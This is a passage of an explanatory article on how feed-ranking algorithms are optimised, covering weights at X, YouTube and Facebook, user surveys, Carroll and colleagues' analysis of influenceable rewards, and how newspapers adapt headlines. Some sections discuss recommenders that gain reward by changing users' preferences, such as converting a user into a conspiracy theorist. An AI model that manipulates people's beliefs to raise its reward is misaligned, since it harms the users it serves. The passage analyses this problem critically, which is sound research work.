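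Two explanations fit a lasting increase. The recommender may have discovered an existing taste for celebrity videos and adjusted the feed, or the video may have changed the viewers. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these by splitting what people watched into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that the user played}$$

The recommender controls which videos are shown, and the user mostly controls which of those are played. After the campaign, the feed shifted towards categories that celebrity fans also tend to watch, as it would if the recommender had learned. Users also played a larger share of what they were shown, but this increase occurred in nearly all categories and wasn't clearly related to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender learned and also got better at choosing videos within each category.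 They can't rule out that the campaign made people like the platform more in general, although viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, didn't change.

Some details fit their account less well. Over the following eight weeks, the share of celebrity entertainment in the feed rose by only 0.6%, while games rose by 3.9%. The recommender takes the time of day into account, so people who stay up later may see more of whatever it serves at 3 a.m. In that case, the change in the feed could be a result of the new habit rather than its cause.

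Either way, the experiment shows that one altered recommendation can be followed by weeks of extra use, the kind of delayed reward a tampering system would need. It doesn't show user tampering, because staff chose the boost and wanted the opposite result. But a team that picked its campaigns by their effect on usage would keep this one, regardless of the celebrities' message.

Companies could find out more but have little reason to. Carroll and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that outsiders need permission to study these systems from the inside, and that granting it would risk bad publicity for the platform. Rawat observes that YouTube's published tests of its RL policy didn't measure whether anyone's preferences had changed.

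A platform could run the missing test with its existing tools. It would train two otherwise identical rankers on the same logs, one to maximize only the next reaction and the other to maximize reward over weeks, and randomly assign users to them for several months. It would then move everyone to the same feed, chosen without using their recent history. If the two groups still clicked on different things, the rankers must have changed their users differently, because both groups would now be seeing the same feed. To find out why, engineers could retrain the long-term ranker on simulated users whose tastes never change, and check whether it still made the same first recommendations to users it already had plenty of data on.

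## What should a feed be told to maximise?

Most feeds rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Models learn the probability of each reaction from data, but the company sets the weights to reflect what it wants. In the earlier example of Juan's feed, the running video ranked above the Milky Way article when likes and comments counted equally. The article moves ahead once a comment is worth more than three likes. If a comment is worth 15 likes, the article scores 0.49 and the video 0.25.

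X released its code in May 2026 without the weights, then published them on 13 August, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, although some readers concluded that it does. If a viewer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what it would gain from a 47% chance of a like. Reports are so rare that a much smaller weight would hardly affect the ranking.

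The weights have changed since. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release, reports that by late 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and relative to a like, the penalty fell from about 86 to 79.

Companies also set objectives above the level of the formula. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop of 18 people that included staff from seven large platforms. They describe three such levels: the metrics companies use to decide whether to launch a feature, usually after a test of one or two weeks; team goals, which a company measures over 6 to 12 months by comparison with users who never got the new features; and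 company-wide targets such as daily users and revenue. Companies use the formula's weights to pursue these objectives, and change the weights when they seem to be failing.

### YouTube: clicks, watch time, surveys

In 2008 YouTube recommended the same popular videos to everyone. It later ranked videos by clicks, and YouTube's own history of the system illustrates the problem with a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, only to find someone in a bedroom talking about the match. Ranking by clicks counts each of these videos as a success, even though the fan didn't want them. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to its ranking, and views immediately fell by 20%. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a YouTube engineer's report that retention (how reliably people keep using the service) rose in the long run.

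Maximising watch time fixed the problem of clickbait thumbnails, but it didn't stop people staying up late to watch videos. The engineer who wrote YouTube's history admits to staying up watching random videos when learning a language would have been a better use of the time. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

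In its surveys, YouTube asks people to rate a video they watched from one to five stars. Only videos with four or five stars count towards "valued watchtime", so half an hour spent on a two-star video adds nothing. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks the predictions against answers held back from training. People tend to give fours and fives to nearly everything. To counter this, one version of the survey offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

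Satisfaction also has limits as a target. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore also scores videos for authoritativeness, using models trained on human evaluations, and it demotes "borderline" videos that nearly break its rules. It reports a 70% drop, as a result, in US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. YouTube's help page now lists two goals for the system: helping viewers find videos they want to watch, and maximising their long-term satisfaction.

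YouTube still uses clicks and watch time as signals, so each new objective corrected the previous one instead of replacing it. Its history doesn't include a test of how much the surveys changed what people see or whether viewers regret less of it.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Using leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found in their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the change was also motivated by a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, which staff feared might eventually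 lead people to stop using Facebook.

Facebook measured success in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how close the two people were. At 30 points a comment, Juan's Milky Way article would beat the running video by 0.94 to 0.40. The points didn't depend on whether a comment was congratulatory or insulting.

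KEYT reported from the documents that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what they found meaningful, and that they cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. The multipliers reflected this finding, but the large gaps between types of reaction are harder to justify with it.

The change largely achieved its business aims. In tests in August 2018, time on Facebook fell as predicted, comments declined more slowly, and the number of daily users mostly improved. But data scientists at the company found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares, which the new formula favoured. They also heard complaints from outside the company, including from the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, who wrote that the most divisive posts were the ones going viral.

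Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Spanish parties reported that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame the algorithm. Still, parties in several countries described the same incentive, and it fits what Facebook's staff found in the data.

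The partisan effects in the United States are less clear. Republican leaders complained to Facebook in June 2018, and a former Trump campaign strategist believed that the change was meant to limit conservative videos. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, outside researchers later concluded that Republican groups had benefited, but said they couldn't tell what had caused the shift without access to the algorithm.

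Facebook revised the formula in stages. Its staff singled out "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced this boost for political and health posts, after finding in tests that the reduction cut the spread of false content. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change and would not do so if it meant a material loss of MSI. Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher. Two other platforms at their workshop also had separate rules for political and health posts.

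A Facebook spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. This is a fair answer to those who blame the 2018 change for polarisation in general, but it doesn't address the parties' narrower complaint that the change rewarded them for attacking each other.

Facebook also tested the change against its stated purpose. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another test, 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz report that many users surveyed in summer 2018 thought their feeds had got worse. They mention no comparison group, so the randomised result deserves more weight, though it shows a very small benefit.

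### What Twitter's ranking amplified

Facebook's documents can't show how its choices compared with what each user would have asked for. Milli, Carroll and colleagues made that comparison for Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

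People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking, so the comparison with followed accounts shows what the ranking added. The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
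| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking was slightly better than chronological order overall but worse for politics. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they thought platforms select rankings that bring users back. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

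Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed had less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, which suggests that people want to hear their opponents criticised even when they consider what they want to see. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

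The third feed had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get better results. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they rated tweets one by one in a survey rather than while scrolling. The audit measured immediate reactions, and testing whether they last would require experiments that change people's feeds for weeks.

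In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. Users tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but X's ranking tended to amplify values they held less strongly, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

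People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did. Among Democrats, the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative, perhaps because they were replying to argue. Twitter's published 2023 formula weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like, so arguing with a post could lead a ranker to show the user more like it. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this mechanism causally, and their engagement data came from only 149 people.

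### Why clicks can misreport wants

Economists call people's choices their revealed preferences, and usually treat them as good evidence of what people want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could infer that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, a refill would probably be welcome, but the host sees only a nearly empty bowl in both cases.

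Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive self, which they call system 1, reacts to each item immediately. A reflective self, system 2, decides whether to open the app, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. After each item there is a probability $q$ that system 2 still wants more. There is also a probability $p$ that the item hooks system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one regardless. The expected number of items in a session is then

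$$\frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term counts the items the user wanted and the second counts those watched on impulse afterwards. Suppose each wanted item is worth 1.5 to the user, an unwanted one is worth nothing, and the time spent on any item would have been worth 1 elsewhere.

| Feed | Wanted items | Impulse items | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
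| More worth watching | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Harder to put down | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 10 | 6 | 16 | −1 |

An A/B test on session length would score the second and third feeds equally, though one improved on the original and the other made the user worse off. In the last row, the user is better off not visiting, so the reflective self stops opening the app. Engagement could climb steadily until a company's heaviest users suddenly deleted their accounts.

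The platform's only goal in this model is its users' welfare. It goes wrong because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they want, so changing its business model wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

### What engagement gets right

Dropping engagement entirely would be a mistake. Platforms that keep some users on a roughly chronological feed find that those users spend much less time there and are less likely to stay. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, says this is why platforms rank by engagement. In Twitter's long-running comparison, people with the chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Their feed also had an 8% higher rate of "marginally abusive" posts, although the ranked feed had quality filters that may account for the difference.

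Staff at the workshop generally found that reactions requiring effort or intent, such as long comments, bookmarks and follows, predict retention better than quick ones. Epstein and colleagues' results for likes and reposts suggest that people often engage with what they value. Engagement data also exist for every post a user sees, while almost nobody will fill in a survey for each one.

The retention evidence is limited, however, because returning to a feed is also behaviour, and may no more reflect a considered preference than the party guest returning next week and finishing the crisps again. Retention shows that people get something from a ranked feed that they don't get from a chronological one, but not that they would choose that ranking on reflection.

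### Other things to count

Moehring and colleagues argue that platforms don't have to choose between today's default feeds and chronological ones, since they can add other signals to the score that ranks posts.

The most direct approach is to ask users about individual posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys, though KGI, the Georgetown University institute behind *Better Feeds*, found that survey signals are far from widespread. Because platforms survey a random sample of posts and users, the answers don't come mainly from the small minority who do most of the clicking. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predictions of whether users would find them worth their time reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

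Surveys are sparse, though, so a model has to predict most of the answers, often from engagement data. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained around 4% of the variation. Answers also depend heavily on wording. Asking whether a post makes you angry gets different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Companies can therefore choose an innocuous question that justifies a decision they have already made. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its existing measures of misinformation.

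Retention measures something closer to the company's interest and perhaps the user's. It can reveal the harm done by tricks that work only briefly. Facebook once removed some quality rules, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed. After two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks but had more than recovered after three months. In both cases, a launch test of one or two weeks would have made the worse feed look better.

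Retention is measured too late to show which post brought the user back, so Pinterest looked for signs within the session. Retention also wouldn't distinguish a net value of 5.5 from one of 1 in the model above, because people there keep coming back as long as a visit is worth anything at all. And it counts habit as much as satisfaction, so a user who can't stop checking the app looks like a success.

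Quality scores rate a post regardless of who is looking at it. LinkedIn, for example, predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice. In 2019 Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality under its own scoring system, so such scores can directly counteract engagement. But somebody has to define quality, and a user may reasonably enjoy what a rater dislikes. When the subject is politics, people whose posts score badly will suspect bias, as the Republicans who met with Facebook did.

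Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree, to try to avoid appointing someone to judge which posts are good. Suppose 60% of left-wing users and 4% of right-wing users would like one post, while 25% of each group would like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post ranks higher on average likes, by 32% to 25%. If the score multiplies the two rates, the second ranks higher, by 0.0625 to 0.024. A 2020 Facebook study found that comments with engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. Twitter used a similar principle to choose which user-written notes to attach to misleading tweets, and its researchers found that people rated the chosen notes as more helpful.

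Agreement across groups is a poor test when a minority has a justified complaint that no other group likes, or when a falsehood comforts everyone. A feed that relied on bridging alone would probably come to favour uncontroversial posts, such as those about animals and recipes. Bridging also requires choosing which division matters, and the right choice may differ between a school board dispute and a national election.

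Broader goals are even harder to use. Ranking changes typically shift measures such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. One platform at the workshop advised keeping the scope narrow, saying that reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers is achievable but raising general well-being is very difficult.

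### Before, during or after?

Every objective so far relies on the user's preferences at the time the platform measures them. Someone who has spent a year on a feed full of political fights may click on the next one and sincerely say in a survey that it was worth their time. If the feed helped create that preference, satisfying it is weak evidence that the feed has served them well.

Carroll and colleagues work through this problem in their 2024 paper on influenceable reward functions, the source of the earlier example in which a system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. They extend the Markov decision process with a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and the same event can earn a different reward under each value of it. Someone therefore has to decide which $\theta$ does the judging.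 If $r_t(\theta)$ is the reward for step $t$ as judged from cognitive state $\theta$, the three obvious totals over $H$ steps are

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_0)}_{\text{before}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_t)}_{\text{during}} \qquad \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t(\theta_H)}_{\text{after}}$$

In the earlier example, each exposure was worth −100 to the original Bob and +100 to the converted one. Five exposures therefore total −500 by his original preferences and +500 by his final ones. If each exposure is judged by the preferences he has at the time, the total is +300, because he hates only the first.

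A reinforcement-learning recommender that counts clicks uses the middle version, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. It therefore has the incentive described earlier to convert Bob. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because his original preferences then count for nothing and converting him raises the reward even over a single step.

Maximising Bob's original preferences can trap him, even though it looks safer. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to have doubts. Asking him again every month wouldn't necessarily help, because if he never gets the chance to change his mind, he will keep giving the same answer. A system that follows original preferences can also still influence people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a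 man named Derek longs to be a poet. An assistant designed to serve that ambition encourages him until he becomes one, and keeps encouraging him although he now hates it.

The paper compares five further objectives, and each has its own drawback.

| Objective | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the system | Rules out helping them improve on those, and can still reward influence |
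| Maximise reward as it happens, but leave the person's preferences on their natural course | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Count only the present step | Still rewards clickbait |
| Pick one set of preferences as the right one | Someone has to pick, and the system may still push people away from it |
| Act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off | Often permits only doing nothing |

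Carroll and colleagues propose the last of these themselves. They call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward, $EU_\theta$, is at least that of doing nothing under every reachable cognitive state:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

The system picks a policy that passes and that no other passing policy improves on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This rule allows influence that all the versions would welcome, but it allows nothing in Bob's case because his two selves disagree about every exposure.

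It isn't clear what doing nothing means for a newsfeed. A blank screen is no use as a baseline, and the recommender influences even a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people choose whom to follow partly from what the ranking has already shown them. Carroll and colleagues accept that such a baseline can be hard to define, and suggest extra caution about influence in those cases.

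Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers can either restrict a system to clear improvements and risk making it nearly useless, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which of those wishes count. But their analysis assumes designers who care only about the user's welfare, and they expect commercial pressure to make the problem worse.

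## How do creators, publishers and users adapt to the feed?

A feed's objective also affects the people who write posts. They can see how many readers each post gets, and most want more. If the ranking weights comments heavily, posts that provoke comments reach more people, so writers have a reason to produce more of them. This is exo-feedback, the loop that runs through the world outside the recommender. It changes the pool of posts that every feed draws on, including a chronological one.

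### One turn of the loop

Suppose a tenth of the posts people write are angry and the rest are calm. Readers click on 12% of the angry posts they see and 10% of the calm ones. A feed that ignores tone has a click rate of 10.2%. A ranker trained on clicks shows each angry post twice as often as each calm one, so angry posts fill 18% of the feed and the click rate rises to 10.36%. The company sees the higher click rate in an A/B test and launches the ranker.

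An angry post now gets twice as many views as a calm one. Some writers notice and write angrier posts, some calm writers give up, and newcomers copy whatever seems to be working. Eventually 40% of posts are angry. Readers have grown tired of the platform and click on all kinds of posts 10% less than they used to.

| | Angry posts in the pool | Click rate, feed that ignores tone | Click rate, ranker |
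|---|---|---|---|
| Before writers adapt | 10% | 10.2% | 10.36% |
| After writers adapt | 40% | 9.72% | 10.03% |

When the company retrains the ranker on the new log, angry posts still get 1.2 times as many clicks as calm ones, so the model learns the same preference again. If the company repeats its A/B test, the ranker's lead has doubled, from 1.6% to 3.2%. Yet readers now click less than they did on the original feed, which ignored tone. The A/B test doesn't detect this decline because it compares two feeds within one row of the table, and the decline only shows up between rows.

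Year-long comparison groups wouldn't reveal the damage either, because those users read posts from the same pool as everyone else. The company could see its overall click rate fall, but seasons, news and competitors also affect it. Showing some posts at random corrects for the old ranker hiding posts, but it can't recover posts that nobody wrote. To measure the change properly, a platform would have to divide writers as well as readers into separate groups, much as Google divided the videos in its exploration experiment.

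Nobody in this example wants an angrier platform. The model predicts clicks, the writers want readers, and the engineers launch the version that performs best. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan calls social media platforms "complex systems", meaning that their overall behaviour is hard to work out from their parts.

Platforms sometimes try to counter these tactics. X's ranking gives a predicted reply between two people who follow each other about 28 times the weight of a like, which rewards posts that prompt replies. According to Mick, X added labels in November 2026 for posts that seem to push people to reply, share or click, and under its code, predicted replies to a labelled post don't count towards that post's ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick can't confirm that the penalty is live. If it is, writers will presumably look for ways to prompt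 responses without being labelled.

### Print headlines and online headlines

Newspapers have strong reasons to follow the ranking. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) explains that even a newspaper funded by subscriptions can't ignore the ranking, because it finds new subscribers through social media and news aggregators. A print newspaper sells its stories as a bundle, so entertainment can help pay for investigations. Online, though, each article earns its own advertising revenue, and editors can change a headline as the clicks come in.

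The growth of news video may be one result of adapting to the feed. In a 2026 survey of 48 markets, 77% of respondents had watched online news video in the past week, but most said they would rather read the news. Capozza and colleagues infer that supply and platform ranking account for much of the shift to video. People may also watch more video than they say they want to.

Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, looked for this kind of adaptation at eleven major US newspapers between April 2017 and December 2024. Newspapers often give an article one headline in print and another online. Because both headlines are for the same story, the differences between them show what editors changed for the online audience. Shen matched the print and online versions by the first 300 characters of the article, then used web links to find the newspapers' Facebook posts about them.

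The slant score is based on whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress use a headline's phrases more often, and by how much. Negative scores lean Democratic and positive scores lean Republican. For one New York Times article, the Facebook post and online headline read "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and scored −7.17. The print headline, "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", scored 0. Many readers would find "dismantling" the more hostile word, so the score is better treated as a measure of party vocabulary than of bias.

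Online headlines leaned further left than print headlines on average, except at the Wall Street Journal, where they leaned further right. Online headlines were also more negative overall. Similarly, Capozza and colleagues report that major German newspapers' online headlines are considerably more likely to be emotional than their print headlines.

The added slant comes from a minority of articles. In Shen's tally of about 406,000 articles, 90% had the same slant score in both versions, and that score was nearly always zero. Among the rest, 57% leaned further left online and 43% leaned further right.

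### What happened when Facebook changed the reward

Print and online headlines could differ simply because their readers differ. To isolate Facebook's influence, Shen compared headlines from before and after 19 July 2022, when Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show less political content. Each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with 0.71 points of difference between that headline and the Facebook post in the three weeks before the announcement, and 0.41 points in the three weeks after.

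Average views per post fell by 27%, but the proportion of viewers who commented or shared hardly changed, which suggests that readers' tastes had stayed the same. The newspapers posted as often as before, and the emotional tone of their posts didn't move closer to that of print. Shen ran the same test on randomly chosen dates and found no significant effect.

This is good evidence that editors respond to the ranking, but it doesn't show that they became more moderate. For each point of slant in the print headline, the Facebook post had 0.34 points before the announcement and 0.63 after, so posts about these stories moved closer to print by keeping more of the headline's slant. Editors seem to have rewritten political headlines less once rewriting brought fewer views, which is also Shen's explanation.

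### Where the 90% comes from

Shen's best-known estimate is that changing Facebook's algorithm could eliminate roughly 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. Nobody has tried this on Facebook. The estimate comes from a counterfactual simulation in which Shen modeled readers, Facebook's ranker and newspapers, fitted the model to the data, and then removed parts of the ranker.

In the model, a post with slant $s$ appeals to a reader by an amount

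$$W = \dots + \alpha(s-\lambda)^2 - \beta(s-\mu)^2$$

where $\lambda$ is the slant that readers expect from that newspaper and $\mu$ is the reader's own position. The first term rewards surprise, as when a liberal newspaper posts something conservative. The second penalises distance from the reader's views. The ranker's score for the post has the same two terms with weights of its own, plus a term for predicted engagement:

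$$\hat{W} = \dots + \hat\alpha(s-\lambda)^2 - \hat\beta(s-\mu)^2 + \zeta \log\left(1+e^{W}\right)$$

Editors decide whether to push each headline left, push it right or leave it alone. Judging by the fitted model, they do this to get views and place no significant value on comments and shares for their own sake. Shen then set different weights in the ranker to zero and let the simulated editors adjust.

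| What the simulated ranker ignores | Fall in removable slant |
|---|---|
| Slant itself ($\hat\alpha = \hat\beta = 0$) | 90% |
| Predicted engagement ($\zeta = 0$) | 16% |
| Both | 100% |

The percentages are shares of "removable" slant, the most that any change in the model could eliminate. Some added slant always remains because editors also act for reasons that are modeled as random. If half of the added slant were removable, for example, the first change would cut added slant by 45%.

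It is also unclear what the first change would mean in practice. Facebook has said it ranked posts by predicted engagement, but not that it rewarded slant directly. The weights $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ may reflect other things correlated with slant, such as clicks or reading time, or errors in Facebook's predictions. Ignoring predicted comments and shares is the easiest change for a company to make, but it removes only 16%.

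Shen also estimates that Facebook's algorithm tripled the reward for slant relative to readers' own preferences. The estimate adds an engagement weight of about 2 to a direct response roughly as strong as the readers'. That total looks too high, because in the formula, making a post more appealing raises the engagement term by only $\zeta$ times the chance that a viewer comments or shares, which is about 0.4% in Shen's data. The engagement term would then add only about 1% to the readers' own response to slant, which would help explain why ignoring engagement has such a modest effect in the simulation.

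### A model of likes, shares and extreme views

Ranking can also change what people read even when writers don't adapt. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, Journal of Public Economics, 2026) models a platform with a fixed pool of news items. Each item takes a position on a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. The items' positions and the users' beliefs are each spread around the truth in a bell curve.

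Users arrive one at a time, and each goes through the same steps:

1. The user clicks on an item, favouring those near the top of the list. Most users also favour items on their own side.
2. If the item's position is within half a standard deviation of the user's belief, the user may "highlight" it, meaning like or share it.
3. The item gains one point for the click and $\eta$ more points for a highlight. The platform then re-sorts the list by points for the next user.

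The parameter $\eta$ is the one that matters most, because it sets how much the platform rewards likes and shares compared with clicks. The crucial assumption is that people with more extreme beliefs highlight more. In the simplest version, the chance that a user is someone who highlights at all is

$$p_A = 1 - e^{-z^2/2}$$

where $z$ is the distance of the user's belief from the middle, in standard deviations. That gives 12% for someone half a standard deviation out, 39% at one and 86% at two.

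An item's expected share of clicks is then roughly proportional to

$$\left(1 + \eta\,\mu_H(y)\right) f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is how common items at position $y$ are and $\mu_H(y)$ is how many highlights such an item gets per click. Suppose an item near the truth gets 0.05 highlights per click and a more extreme one gets 0.25. With $\eta = 0$, each click earns both items one point. With $\eta = 100$, each click earns the first item 6 points on average and the second 26. The extreme item moves up the list, where moderate users also click on it.

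Germano and colleagues define misinformation as the average distance between the truth and the items people click on, and polarisation as the gap between the items the two sides choose. They also simulated a version in which everyone is equally likely to highlight, whatever their beliefs.

| Who highlights more | Weight on highlights ($\eta$) | Polarisation | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with extreme beliefs | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
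| People with extreme beliefs | 100 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Nobody in particular | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Nobody in particular | 100 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Engagement rises with $\eta$ in both versions. This creates the trade-off in the first version, where a platform that cares only about engagement should make $\eta$ as large as possible, while a society that cares only about misinformation and polarisation would want it near zero. The second version has no such conflict because most people's beliefs are close to the truth. Most highlights therefore go to accurate items, and rewarding highlights pools what users know.

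Which version applies seems to depend on the subject. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than ten million US Facebook users, in which people at the political extremes shared a disproportionate amount of the political news. The data showed no such pattern for sport and entertainment. The benign version may therefore describe restaurant reviews or practical health advice fairly well.

Personalising the ranking, so that each side's clicks count more towards the list it sees, raises engagement and polarisation in both versions. It hardly affects misinformation, because it mostly replaces inaccurate items from the other side with inaccurate items from the reader's own side.

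The main results assume that the truth lies close to the middle of opinion, so extreme items are inaccurate by construction. This is reasonable for some factual questions, but it would be wrong about a small group that was right before everyone else. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the truth is far from the point that divides the two sides.

### Testing the model against surveys

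Germano and colleagues treat Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" as a large increase in $\eta$. Using surveys of about 26,600 people in Italy from June 2017 to June 2018, they compared those who formed their political opinions partly through the internet with those who didn't. After the switch, the internet users became 4.6 percentage points more likely to place themselves outside the moderate centre, from a base of 36% in the whole sample. The difference appeared from the third month. Their hostility towards other parties also rose, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the paper's table, but 0.9 according to its text.

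In a comparison of Facebook users with users of other social media in the United States between 2016 and 2019, Facebook users became 4 to 7 percentage points more likely after the switch to call themselves very liberal or very conservative, from a base of 19%.

These results fit the model, but other explanations are possible. Italy held a general election in March 2018, which may have kept affecting people after the vote, although leaving out the months before it made the estimates larger. The Italian survey also asked about the internet in general, not Facebook. Neither survey recorded what people saw, so the results can't separate a change in ranking from a change in what parties and publishers posted. Some European parties told Facebook that this second change had happened.

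The surveys didn't test the prediction about misinformation, and the closest evidence goes against it. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) followed Americans through the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic, using repeated surveys and records of their online activity. Using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. The study tested platform use, not changes in $\eta$, but some decline would be likely if ranking had badly distorted what people believed.

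### Ranking as a selection environment

That model keeps the pool of posts fixed, and most research on feeds likewise examines how ranking affects readers. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary for the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that this leaves out how ranking affects what people post. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" that rewards some messages. People who post learn what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of information for everyone.

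This kind of selection can happen even if writers don't understand the algorithm. It happens when messages differ, some reach more people because of the difference, and writers copy the successful ones. It can also happen without copying if angry writers gain followers while calm ones get discouraged and stop posting.

The idea could reconcile small effects on individual readers with a large change in what there is to read. Experiments that change people's feeds for a few months have had mixed effects on their political attitudes, but both groups in such an experiment read from the same pool of posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal a change in the pool.

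They are equally compatible with no change, so the argument needs evidence about supply. Shen's newspaper study provides some evidence, but it shows a change in the wording of mainstream headlines, not in the amount of false information. Germano and colleagues' model also suggests that selection could favour accurate messages on subjects where extreme users don't do most of the sharing.

### What likes teach people to post

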